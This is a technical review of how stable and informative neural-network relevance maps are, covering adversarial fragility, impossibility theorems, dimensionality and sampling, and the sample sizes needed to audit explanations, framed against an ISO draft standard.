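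Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) use the Hessian in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* to show how high dimensionality can make relevance less stable. For a single neuron with weights w and a smooth activation function g, the gradient is g′(w·x) times w. A small change δ to the input changes every relevance score by the same proportion, roughly (w·δ) g″/g′. If every feature shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For 150,528 equal weights whose squares add up to 1, this is about 388ε. Shifts in random directions mostly cancel, so w·δ is typically only about as large as ε.

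ISO's draft mentions high dimensionality but gives no mechanism. This is a plausible one, though it only magnifies the effect of existing curvature. With a single neuron, it would not change the pattern of the heatmap, because all the scores grow or shrink together. The pattern changes when a network has several neurons with different weights and the shift affects them differently.

### Small changes to the input

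For their main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues tested a network called SqueezeNet on 512 photographs it had classified correctly, all from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They searched for changes to each photograph that would alter its relevance map as much as possible without moving any pixel value by more than a fixed amount or changing the predicted class. The search ran for 300 small steps, each in the direction that increased the difference from the original map. A ReLU network has no curvature inside a region, so the search would have no direction to follow. They therefore used a smooth activation function to find the changes, and the same changes also worked on the original network.

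One version of the attack reduced the relevance of the pixels that had originally scored highest, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrated relevance in an area the attacker chose. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the relevance to a cloud above the truck, and the network still returned "trailer truck".

The experiment covered the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. When every pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the 1,000 most relevant pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three methods. Deliberate attacks changed the results much more, and integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. Results for the smaller images of the CIFAR-10 collection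 were more resistant than those for ImageNet images. This fits the argument about dimensionality, although the experiment also used different networks for the two collections.

The overlap figure overstates how much random noise visibly changes the maps. Neighbouring pixels can swap places in the ranking without much visible effect, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. For comparison, two random selections of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would overlap by about 2%.

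Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how far an explanation can move between similar inputs. For each input x, they searched a small neighbourhood for the input x′ that gives the largest value of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The change in relevance between two inputs can be measured as the distance between their relevance maps divided by the distance between the inputs. Tests covered LIME and SHAP on tabular data, and both of these plus several gradient-based methods on handwritten digits. The explanations were stable for a linear classifier but often unstable for neural networks. For two photographs that look the same, a network returned "bull mastiff" with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the saliency maps were very different.

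Methods that perturb the input were less stable in these tests than gradient-based ones, and LIME was particularly unstable. This ranking is only approximate, because the ratio depends on the scale of the scores, so a method that produces larger numbers gets a larger ratio for the same proportional change. The search for worst cases was also shorter for LIME and SHAP, with 40 evaluations instead of 200, and may have missed them.

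If curvature causes the instability, then reducing it should make the maps more stable. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, first proved a limit on how much a gradient map can change. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds H*, the gradients at two inputs differ by at most H* times the length of the path between them. The researchers then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three measures that lower the curvature. They used weight decay, which penalises large weights, and added an estimate of the Hessian's size to the quantity that training minimises. They also replaced the ReLU with Softplus, a rounded version of it:

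Softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

The second derivative of softplus is at most β/4, so a smaller β makes it bend more gradually. With β = 10, the small network's gradient for each feature would be 0.99 at (1, 0.5) and 0.27 at (0.4, 0.5), instead of the 1 and 0 that ReLU gives.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the networks by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range to the 10,000 test images, then correlating the maps from before and after.

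| Method | Ordinary network | Network with all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Every method improved, which is good evidence that curvature was a cause. Moderate settings kept accuracy comparable, while strong weight decay lowered it sharply. But the table is a poor guide to which method to use, because a map that depends little on the network is likely to be stable for that reason alone. Guided backpropagation, for example, was among the most stable methods but failed Adebayo's test with random weights.

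### Transformations that the network ignores

These experiments keep the prediction fixed and treat a change in the map as a problem, but a network can reach the same prediction for different reasons. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, ruled this out by using networks that give exactly the same output after certain transformations of the input. One network classified electrocardiograms and gave the same result when the recording was shifted in time. Others ignored the order of the points in a three-dimensional scan or the position of a garment in a picture.

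If an electrocardiogram shifts by one second, its relevance map should also shift by one second and otherwise stay the same. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this property equivariance and measure it as the cosine similarity between the map of the transformed input and the transformed map of the original input, where 1 is a perfect match.

The gradient passes the test whenever the network is exactly invariant and the transformation only rearranges the input values. Methods with a baseline can pass if the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged, as a shift does with a uniformly grey image. Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, failed. In one example, a network gave a picture of a T-shirt the same probability before and after a shift, but the two Gradient SHAP maps showed different patterns. Since the network treats the two pictures identically, the difference must come from the method.

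One remedy is to average explanations over many transformed copies of the input. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on explanations that detect whether a concept is present, and the results became steadily more consistent as they added copies. This also works for relevance maps if one shifts each map back into place before averaging.

Networks that were only approximately invariant were harder to explain consistently. In one study, the outputs of image classifiers stayed almost the same under rotations and reflections throughout training, but their gradients stopped rotating and reflecting with the image. This can happen because a small difference between two functions' outputs doesn't limit the difference between their slopes. For example, x + 0.001 sin(1000x) always stays within 0.001 of x, but its slope varies between 0 and 2.

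Mirror images are a practical example, since flipping a photograph of a dog rarely changes what it shows. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) compares relevance maps before and after horizontal flips for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. For ViT-B/16, penalising inconsistent explanations during training raised the stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy slightly, from 93.60% to 93.32%. For the larger ViT-L/16, the stability score rose from 0.15 to 0.23. Two earlier training methods lowered accuracy more and did not improve the stability of ViT-B/16.

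### Measurements on newer networks

Most of the early experiments used convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 relevance methods on one convolutional network and seven kinds of vision transformer, using the same 1,000 images. They measured max-sensitivity, the largest change in a relevance map under small changes to the image, so lower scores are better. Saliency maps scored 0.77 on the convolutional ResNet-50 and 2.69 on the transformer ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, scored 0.24 and 0.70 respectively.

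Transformers were not always worse than other networks. Saliency maps scored 0.79 on EfficientViT-B1, a transformer with a simplified form of attention, almost the same as on ResNet-50. The networks also ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the researchers do not attribute the differences to architecture alone. They used only three altered copies of each image and a single random seed, and a few extreme cases dominate some of the averages. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies, averages 73.5 on one transformer and below 1 on most other networks.

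On ViT-B/16, attention rollout was the most stable method, with a score of 0.09. But the peak of its map fell inside a box around the object in only 64% of the images, compared with about 61% for a random point.

The newest results still show the problem that Ghorbani and colleagues described in 2017. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, report that input changes too small to see can drastically alter integrated-gradients maps without changing the prediction. Their alternative weights the gradients along the path differently, with a setting that trades gradient information for stability. Across eleven convolutional networks and transformers, it was on average about 47 times as stable as the next-best method and scored about the same on tests of how accurately the maps rank features.

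Paraphrasing is a natural way to produce a similar text input. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) applies a stability score based on SHAP to film reviews and their paraphrases. The score fell in all twelve combinations of model, dataset and split, by between 9% and 23%, and explanations could shift even when the predicted label stayed the same. The three models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, are much older and smaller than current language models. Some change in the explanations is appropriate, because a paraphrase may no longer contain the word that received most of the relevance.

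### Three causes of a changed map

Relevance maps often differ because the network uses different features on different inputs. A classifier may recognise a car by its wheels in a street photograph and by its roofline in a snowy one. An explanation method that highlighted the same features in both photographs would be wrong about one of them. This variation limits how far one can generalise from a single map, but it is not a fault in the explanation.

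Sometimes the method itself is unstable. LIME can give different results for the same input because it draws a random sample, and Gradient SHAP's random baselines produced different maps for inputs that the network treated identically. Both problems are easy to test for, either by rerunning the method on the same input with a new random seed or by applying a transformation that the network is known to ignore. If the map changes in either test, the change cannot come from the network.

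The third cause is manipulation, which may not be detectable from the map alone. Dombrowski and colleagues summarise their 2019 attack, which went further than Ghorbani's. It made invisible changes to the input that produced almost any map the attacker wanted, while all the class scores stayed nearly the same. Other researchers altered the network instead, so that it gave the same outputs on all realistic data but produced a misleading map of the attacker's choice. Comparing predictions before and after the alteration would therefore not expose it. A lender could use this method to hide a credit model's reliance on a discriminatory feature.

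The gradient is difficult to fit into this scheme. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that saliency maps give the correct slope at both the original and the altered photograph, and conclude that the fragility is in the network. They are right about the slope, but someone who reads a saliency map usually wants to know which parts of the photograph made the network return "bull mastiff", and the gradient does not measure that. Those parts are unlikely to have changed when the probability moved by 0.0001.

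Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola draw a similar distinction between purposes. A developer debugging a network may want the explanation to include every influence, however erratic. A scientist using the network to learn about a disease needs to know which features it relies on consistently, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measurements do not show whether instability comes from the network or from the explanation method. The noise tests do not show this either, because the network can arrive at the same prediction in a different way when the input changes. The tests on exactly invariant networks are much narrower in scope, but they do isolate the effect of the method.

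### The impossibility theorems

Even a stable and faithful relevance map may reveal little about how the network would respond if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) treats the use of relevance scores as a test between two hypotheses. For example, a user might want to know whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output, and use the scores to choose an answer.

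The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The set of possible models must be moderately rich, which is easily true of neural networks. The hypotheses must concern the model's behaviour near the input, and the baseline must lie at least partly elsewhere. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee a better result than random guessing. If a rule can guarantee detecting a rising output with probability p, it can guarantee recognising a falling one with probability at most 1 − p. Ignoring the scores and answering "rising" with probability p does equally well.

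Two models with a single feature can give an input the same relevance score but behave differently near it. Suppose the input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever the model's output is in between. Model A is 0.5x, so its output rises from 0 to 0.5. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls to 0.5 at x = 1. Both give a score of 0.5, but near x = 1 the output of model A is rising and that of model B is falling. If the feature is income and the output is a credit score, an applicant learns in both cases that income contributed +0.5, even though earning slightly more would lower the credit score under model B.

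The same construction works with many features. For a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, both integrated gradients and SHAP give each feature the difference between its function's value at the input and at the baseline. Replacing any of these functions with one like model B therefore leaves the score unchanged. ReLU networks can represent both models exactly, since each consists of straight pieces.

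Complete scores are still correct. A score of 0.5 means that the output is 0.5 higher than at the baseline, which is enough for a user who wants to know only that. A trained network may also be much better behaved than model B, but the scores cannot show whether it is.

The theorems do not apply to the gradient because it depends only on how the model behaves very close to the input. At x = 1 the gradient is 0.5 for model A and −1 for model B, so it distinguishes them. However, it describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, and a ripple like the one in x + 0.001 sin(1000x) can make it misleading for larger changes.

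Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly. To find out whether a slightly higher income would help the applicant, one can enter several slightly higher incomes and look at the outputs. Model B, for example, gives 0.4 for an input of 1.1. This takes more runs of the model, but it directly answers the applicant's question for each income tested.

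*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that even for very simple functions, a single correlation between features is enough to make separate scores fail. It also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features cannot. The phrase "not good", for example, would get one score. The difficulty is then choosing the groups.

### What smoothing and narrower questions restore

Smoothing makes a map describe a neighbourhood instead of a single point. If SmoothGrad adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both features of the small network, the average gradient for each feature changes from 1 to 0.96 at (1, 0.5) and from 0 to 0.36 at (0.4, 0.5). The neuron is inactive at (0.4, 0.5), so 0.36 is the wrong slope for that point, but it is more useful than 0 to someone who wants to know whether a moderate increase in x₁ could matter. In Sarpong and Commey's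 terms, SmoothGrad replaces f with a smoothed version, and its scores describe that version.

Some kinds of smoothing can be certified against attacks. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) does this by averaging the map over all points in a ball around the input. The averages for two nearby inputs can differ only by a limited amount, because their balls overlap and the scores at the points they don't share are bounded. But the overlap shrinks quickly in high dimensions. For an image with 150,528 values, two balls share only about 5% of their volume when their centres are a hundredth of a radius apart. An argument from overlap alone therefore covers only very small changes to the input.

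Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, smooth the classifier instead of the attribution map. They prove that certain forms of stability hold if the classifier's output cannot change too quickly as features are masked, and their smoothing gives any classifier this property. They obtain useful guarantees for LIME and SHAP on image and language models. The guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, so they help only organisations willing to use it in place of the original.

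Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, explain why such restrictions on the model matter. Suppose a user knows that a model belongs to some class, such as decision trees, and sees its prediction for one input. The prediction rules out every model in the class that predicts something different for that input, and the explanation then rules out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs than the models left by the prediction alone. This is a low bar, since an explanation can meet it by restricting predictions only in a tiny neighbourhood.

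If a model can be any differentiable function, its gradient at an input x does not constrain its predictions on any finite sample of other inputs. Any model that makes the right prediction at x can be altered very close to x so that it has the reported gradient there and keeps its predictions on the sample. Limiting the size of the gradient does not prevent this, because the gradient can still change arbitrarily fast. Limiting its rate of change as well does prevent it, because the alteration then has to extend over a neighbourhood of x, which makes the gradient informative about the predictions there. This second limit is a limit on curvature, which Dombrowski and colleagues reduced in training. It is also enough to know that the gradient is stable around the particular input, so a relevance map is more useful if its publisher states and justifies how far from that input the scores hold.

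SHAP follows the same pattern. It is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. It can also be uninformative when two features always have the same value, as in the table with two identical columns. SHAP then depends on the model's outputs for combinations of values that never occur. Someone could therefore change those outputs to get the scores they want without changing the prediction for any realistic input.

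Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave the consequences for images to future work. They also extend the results from one explanation to any finite number. If nothing limits the model's complexity, even a thousand relevance maps don't allow a user to draw a sound conclusion about the model's predictions on other inputs.

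## How many inputs would have to be checked when there are many dimensions

If a network's curvature is limited, a relevance map for one input can also hold for nearby inputs. An evaluator could then try to cover the whole domain by checking enough inputs that every point in the domain is close to one of them. ISO notes in the introduction to its draft that the input space of a neural network can be hard to explore exhaustively. The number of inputs required depends on the number of dimensions and on what the evaluator wants to claim.

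### Why neighbourhoods empty out

Suppose that the features are independent and that each takes values between 0 and 1, all equally likely. A region that spans half the range of one feature contains half of the data. A region that spans half the range of two features contains a quarter, and one that spans half the range of each of d features contains a fraction 2^−d. At d = 10, this is about one input in a thousand. At d = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit, the fraction is about 10^−236, so no realistic dataset would contain a second input from the same region.

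A larger region does not solve the problem, because it soon stops being a neighbourhood:

| Number of features | Share of the data in a region spanning half of each range | Part of each range a region must span to hold 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 100 | about 10^−30 | 95.5% |
| 784 | about 10^−236 | 99.4% |

With 784 pixels as features, a region that holds 1% of the data covers almost the full range of each pixel's values, so two images from that region may look nothing alike.

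Instead of requiring a close neighbour, an evaluator could require only that a new input lie between inputs already checked. In one dimension, this means between the smallest and largest checked inputs; in several, it means inside their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue from theory and experiments that above about 100 dimensions a new input almost never falls inside the hull of a dataset. They question whether the hull is a useful guide to how well a network generalises, since networks often do well on inputs outside it. Likewise, a new input's relevance map may be similar to those of the checked inputs even if none of them is nearby, but the evaluator has no local evidence either way.

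### Why real data are less extreme

Real features are correlated. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and almost all random combinations of pixel values look like noise. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) shows the effect on CIFAR-10. It reports that the test images lie outside the convex hull of the training images, but much closer to it than they would with all the pixel values shuffled.

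The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it. A well-known collection of 698 pictures of a sculpted face has 4,096 pixels per picture, but only three things vary: the camera's position in two directions and the lighting. Its intrinsic dimension should therefore be 3.

Researchers don't know the intrinsic dimension of most datasets in advance, so they estimate it from the distances between data points. If the data have m dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by about 2^m. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a method based on this principle to estimate 7 to 13 dimensions for the MNIST collection of handwritten digits and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, which has 150,528 values per image. To check the method, they applied it to pictures from an image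 generator with ten adjustable inputs, and the estimate settled at around 10.

With 13 independent dimensions, a neighbourhood spanning half of each range contains one input in 8,192, which a large dataset can cover. But even with 26 dimensions, the lowest estimate for ImageNet, the neighbourhood contains only one in 67 million, and with the highest estimate it contains one in about nine trillion.

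The estimates are uncertain. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods on images of the digit 1 and reports results from about 8 to 85. For the sculpted face, the results range from 3.5 to 25.7. Newer estimates use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise and can produce many images close to a given one. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses this approach to estimate 66 to 120 dimensions for the ten digits. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a similar result of 66 for the digit 1, but 152 for the digit 9, and describes methods like Pope's as severely underestimating the dimension. At 66 dimensions, the half-range region holds about one input in 10^20, so covering the domain is again infeasible, even for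 handwritten digits.

In ISO's draft, "domain dimensionality" could refer to the attributes that describe a domain, the values in each input, or intrinsic dimension, which is the most relevant to coverage. Pope and colleagues compared the effects of image size and intrinsic dimension on learning, using generated pictures of two dog breeds. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side hardly changed the number of examples a network needed to reach a given accuracy, whereas adding intrinsic dimensions increased it. The experiment was about learning to classify, so it is only indirect evidence about relevance maps. Still, a higher-resolution camera probably does not by itself make a domain harder to cover.

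### Auditing explanations from a sample

The number of inputs also matters to people who don't trust the organisation that gives them explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) gives the example of a company that screens job applications with a classifier and explains each decision. The company controls both the classifier and the explanations, so it could make its decisions look fairer than they are. An auditor, who may be a regulator or a group of applicants, collects a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations and looks for contradictions, but cannot run the classifier on other inputs.

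To make contradictions possible, the framework treats an explanation of the classifier f at the input x as a pair: a region Rₓ around x and a simple classifier gₓ that should agree with f inside the region. The Anchors method produces such pairs explicitly. Its region is a box, such as "has a degree and at least five years' experience", and its simple classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that gradient-based explanations and LIME produce such pairs implicitly, with a linear classifier in a small ball around x, although these methods do not normally specify the ball's size.

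Three quantities describe how good and how local the explanations are. The local loss is the share of inputs in the region for which the simple classifier is wrong:

L(x) = P(gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in Rₓ)

The explainability loss is the share of all inputs whose local loss reaches a threshold γ chosen by the auditor:

L_γ = P(L(x) ≥ γ)

The locality λ is the smallest share of the data distribution contained in any region. The threshold is needed because an average of the local losses could not distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. Locality does not measure quality. A region containing only x has a local loss of zero but gives no information about other inputs, while a region covering the whole domain would need a gₓ that could replace f.

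Suppose the company explains an invitation with the box above, and 2% of applicants fall into it. A sample of 1,000 applicants will include about 20 from the box. If the company rejected three of them, the estimated local loss is 15%. If only one applicant in a million fell into the box, the sample would almost certainly contain nobody else from it, so the company could have made up the explanation without anyone noticing.

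### The bounds

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. The auditor allows a relative error ε₁ in the threshold and an error ε₂ in the estimated share, and ε is the larger of the two. For any auditing procedure and almost any data distribution with at least one continuous feature, some classifier and explainer with locality λ will defeat the auditor. If the sample contains no more than

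n = c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

inputs, where c₀ and c₁ are constants, the estimate of the explainability loss is wrong with a probability of at least one third. For small ε, the data needed therefore grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The explainer in the proof is as simple as Anchors, with boxes and constant answers.

Combining weak evidence from many regions may not get around this problem, as a simplified example shows. In company A, every explanation has a local loss of 10%. In company B, half of the explanations have a local loss of zero and the other half 20%. If the auditor sees only one other applicant per region, that applicant contradicts the explanation 10% of the time in both companies, so the auditor cannot tell them apart. But with a threshold of 15%, the explainability loss is zero for A and 50% for B. With two other applicants per region, the auditor could begin to distinguish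 the companies, because both applicants would contradict the explanation in 1% of A's regions and 2% of B's. The proof constructs harder cases, in which the auditor learns nothing until some region contains on the order of 1/ε inputs.

The upper bound shows that auditing does work when the regions are large enough. The auditor splits the sample in two, selects explanations from the first part and tests them on the inputs from the second part that fall into their regions. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of inputs this requires is at most

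1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

The first term is the number of explanations to test, and the second is the number of inputs needed to test them. With γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.1, the auditor has to measure each local loss to within one percentage point, which takes on the order of 10,000 inputs inside the region. If the region contains a thousandth of the data, the auditor has to draw about 10 million inputs to get that many inside it. As λ shrinks, the two bounds grow at the same rate, but their values can be far apart, so neither gives the exact number of inputs an auditor needs.

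### How small the regions are in practice

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg then construct a dataset for which straight-line explanations must be extremely local. The data lie on three nested spheres that are very close together. The classifier gives one label to the inner and outer spheres and the other label to the middle one. A flat boundary can follow the curve of a sphere only over a small area. At any point on the outer sphere, an explanation with a ball-shaped region therefore either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one input in 19,683 with 10 features and about one in 69 trillion with 30.

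This example is deliberately difficult. The spheres also move closer together as the number of features grows, and at d = 10 the wider gap is already only about three millionths of the radius. For a linear classifier, a single region can cover the entire domain with no loss, even with a million features. Regions can be small when there are many features, but whether they have to be depends on the shape of the network's decision boundary.

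For real images, the argument is less formal. SmoothGrad and LIME produce heatmaps that closely match one particular picture, so Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg would expect the implied linear classifier to work on almost no other natural image. Anchors is designed to produce large regions, and they consider its explanations of low-dimensional tables auditable. For images, however, it fills its regions with unrealistic composites of several pictures, and few real photographs would fall inside. These conclusions are plausible, but they are judgements based on published examples, not measurements of locality.

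The definition of locality is also strict because it takes the smallest region of any input, so one tiny region makes λ tiny even if the others are large. An auditor who is willing to ignore a few rare inputs may need much less data than the bound suggests.

The restriction on access matters more for robustness assessments. A developer who follows ISO's draft normally has the network and can run it on new inputs inside a region, instead of waiting for a sample to include them. If the developer can generate realistic inputs there, the calculation no longer depends on λ. With ε₂ = 0.05, the check would require on the order of 400 explanations and 10,000 runs for each, or four million runs in total, however small the regions are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend giving auditors more access to the model.

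These results do not cover SHAP or other Shapley methods, because a Shapley score comes with neither a region nor a simple classifier. A SHAP score of +0.2 for an applicant's degree, for example, gives an auditor no prediction about the next applicant to compare with the company's decision. Being outside the theorem does not make such scores easier to check. Where the framework does apply, passing the audit is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the classifier throughout its region and still mislead in some other way.

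### Explanations that repeat

An earlier approach covers SHAP by comparing inputs that have the same explanation. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures. Consistency is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation have the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that two inputs have the same prediction when the explanation for one applies to the other, even if the other's own explanation is different. If "has visible wheels" explains why one picture is classified as a car, then a picture with visible wheels that is classified as a bicycle counts against sufficiency, even if its own explanation is "has handlebars". Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out that sufficiency for a single input corresponds to their local loss.

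To estimate consistency from n random inputs, one takes each input in turn, finds the others in the sample that share its explanation and records how many have the same prediction. For sufficiency, one instead compares the input with all the others to which its explanation applies, whatever their own explanations are. For either measure, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

4/n + (Σ p(π) · e^(−(n−1)q(π)))²

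where the sum covers all possible explanations π, p(π) is the share of inputs that receive π, and q(π) is the share to which π applies. For consistency, p and q are the same. The first term falls with the sample size whatever the number of features. The second comes from explanations for which the sample contains no second input to compare. The number of distinct explanations therefore determines how much data the test needs.

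Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated this with decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the correct value was always 1. For a tree with 64 possible explanations, a small sample gave an accurate estimate. For a tree with 2,048, they needed 4,300 inputs for the estimate to reach even 0.9. In another test, an explainer highlighted every word of a film review. No two reviews had the same explanation, so the estimate was 0, although the correct value was again 1.

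In theory, SHAP has perfect consistency, because its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs. Yet the consistency estimates on six datasets were between 0 and 0.03, because exact scores hardly ever repeat. Rounding the scores coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95 for a dataset of census records but left it at 0 for one of chess positions. Rounding also changes what the test measures, because rounded scores no longer add up exactly and the theoretical guarantee does not apply to them.

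Raw relevance maps are the extreme case, because two photographs will practically never have the same 150,528 scores. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every input has its own explanation, a perfectly consistent explainer and one with a consistency of 0.5 can look identical in every finite sample. But if the evaluator divides each picture into a grid of nine parts and records only the part with the most relevance, and the nine results are equally common, 1,000 photographs bring the mean squared error down to at most 0.004, a typical error of about 0.06. The number of pixels does not affect this bound.

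### Averages and rare exceptions

The same is true of a simple average. Suppose an evaluator calculates, for each photograph of a car, the share of the total relevance that falls on the wheels. This is a number between 0 and 1, and its average over n random photographs has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation between photographs. Four times as many photographs halve the error. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without requiring σ:

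P(error ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²)

738 photographs are enough to estimate the true average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whether each photograph has 784 values or 150,528. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use the inequality that gives this number in their proof to work out how many explanations the auditor has to test.

The number of dimensions has only a small effect on how many photographs are needed, even if the evaluator wants an average for every pixel value at once. With 150,528 averages, there are more chances for one to be wrong, but if scores lie between 0 and 1, about 3,100 photographs are enough to keep every average within 0.05 of its true value with the same confidence. Scores without fixed limits, such as gradients, can require more photographs because a few extreme values can make σ very large.

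A random sample can also give an upper limit on how common exceptions are. Suppose the evaluator defines an exception in advance as a car photograph in which the most relevant area does not touch a wheel, and finds none in 300 photographs drawn at random from the domain. If exceptions made up 1% of the domain, the probability of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that exceptions make up less than about 1% of the domain. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 photographs without an exception, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million photographs.

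This result is compatible with the theorem of Günther and colleagues that no finite number of explanations supports a sound conclusion about a sufficiently flexible model's predictions on other inputs. The theorem concerns what a user can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future research. Also, the calculation from 300 photographs concerns how often the relevance maps show a certain pattern, not what the network would return for an untested photograph.

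The 1% is a share of the inputs encountered in use, so the sample has to come from the same distribution. If cars in snow make up 0.5% of the photographs, there is a 22% chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them. Every photograph of a car in snow could be an exception without contradicting the result. If the camera is then used where 20% of its photographs show snow, the share of exceptions could rise to 20%. An evaluator who suspects that snow matters should therefore draw a separate sample of snowy photographs.

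### Which claims the standard's warning concerns

ISO's draft warns about variation between inputs, which is a good reason not to infer from one relevance map what matters for the next input or throughout a neighbourhood. The warning therefore applies to claims about every input or every neighbourhood, which can be impossible to check by sampling when there are many dimensions. It does not rule out claims about an average, or about the share of exceptions, under a known distribution. Variation between inputs makes the average less precise, but the evaluator can measure that variation and draw a larger sample. Even then, the average may not be informative enough.

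The draft allows claims of this kind in its subclause on statistical reliability engineering, where an evaluator estimates the probability that a network violates a robustness property and compares it with a limit set in advance. The relevance subclause could have specified the same approach, provided the evaluator first defined what counts as an exception.

Dimensionality becomes a problem again if the evaluator wants a separate result for every combination of conditions. ISO requires a robustness evaluation for each part of the domain and for "meaningful combinations" of perturbations. Twelve yes-or-no attributes, such as snow, darkness or a dirty lens, have 4,096 combinations, and 300 photographs of each would come to more than 1.2 million. Checking the attributes only in pairs needs far fewer photographs. If the evaluator sets each attribute at random with equal probability, about 1,200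 photographs provide roughly 300 for each of the four settings of every pair. However, the evaluator could still miss an exception that occurs only when snow, darkness and a dirty lens are all present.

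## What is lost when relevance scores are averaged over a dataset

An evaluator can estimate an average relevance score precisely from a few thousand random photographs, however many pixels each photograph has. Many researchers summarise a model with these averages, usually in a bar chart that ranks the features by score. Each bar is an average of thousands of scores, and very different sets of scores can have the same average, so the chart does not fully describe the model.

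### Signed means, absolute means and rankings

Write Rᵢ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) for the relevance score of feature i on the k-th of n inputs. The signed mean Mᵢ and the mean absolute value Aᵢ are

Mᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ Rᵢ(x⁽ᵏ⁾)

Aᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ |Rᵢ(x⁽ᵏ⁾)|

A feature ranking lists the features in order of Aᵢ and often stops after the first ten or twenty. In papers, "global SHAP importance" usually means Aᵢ.

The signed mean preserves completeness, so for a method with a fixed baseline, the features' signed means add up to the average output minus the output at the baseline. But positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at zero, so SHAP attributes the whole output to whichever feature is added second. Averaging over both orders gives each feature a score of x₁x₂/2, which is 0.5 for half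 of the inputs and −0.5 for the other half. The signed mean is therefore 0 for both features, although flipping either one always reverses the sign of the output.

With SHAP, the same thing happens for every model if the features are independent and the evaluator averages over the same distribution that supplies the background data. Combining some features from one random record with the rest from another then gives a record that follows the same distribution. The average output is therefore the same whichever features are present, so every signed mean is exactly zero, even for a weighted sum such as 3x₁ + x₂.

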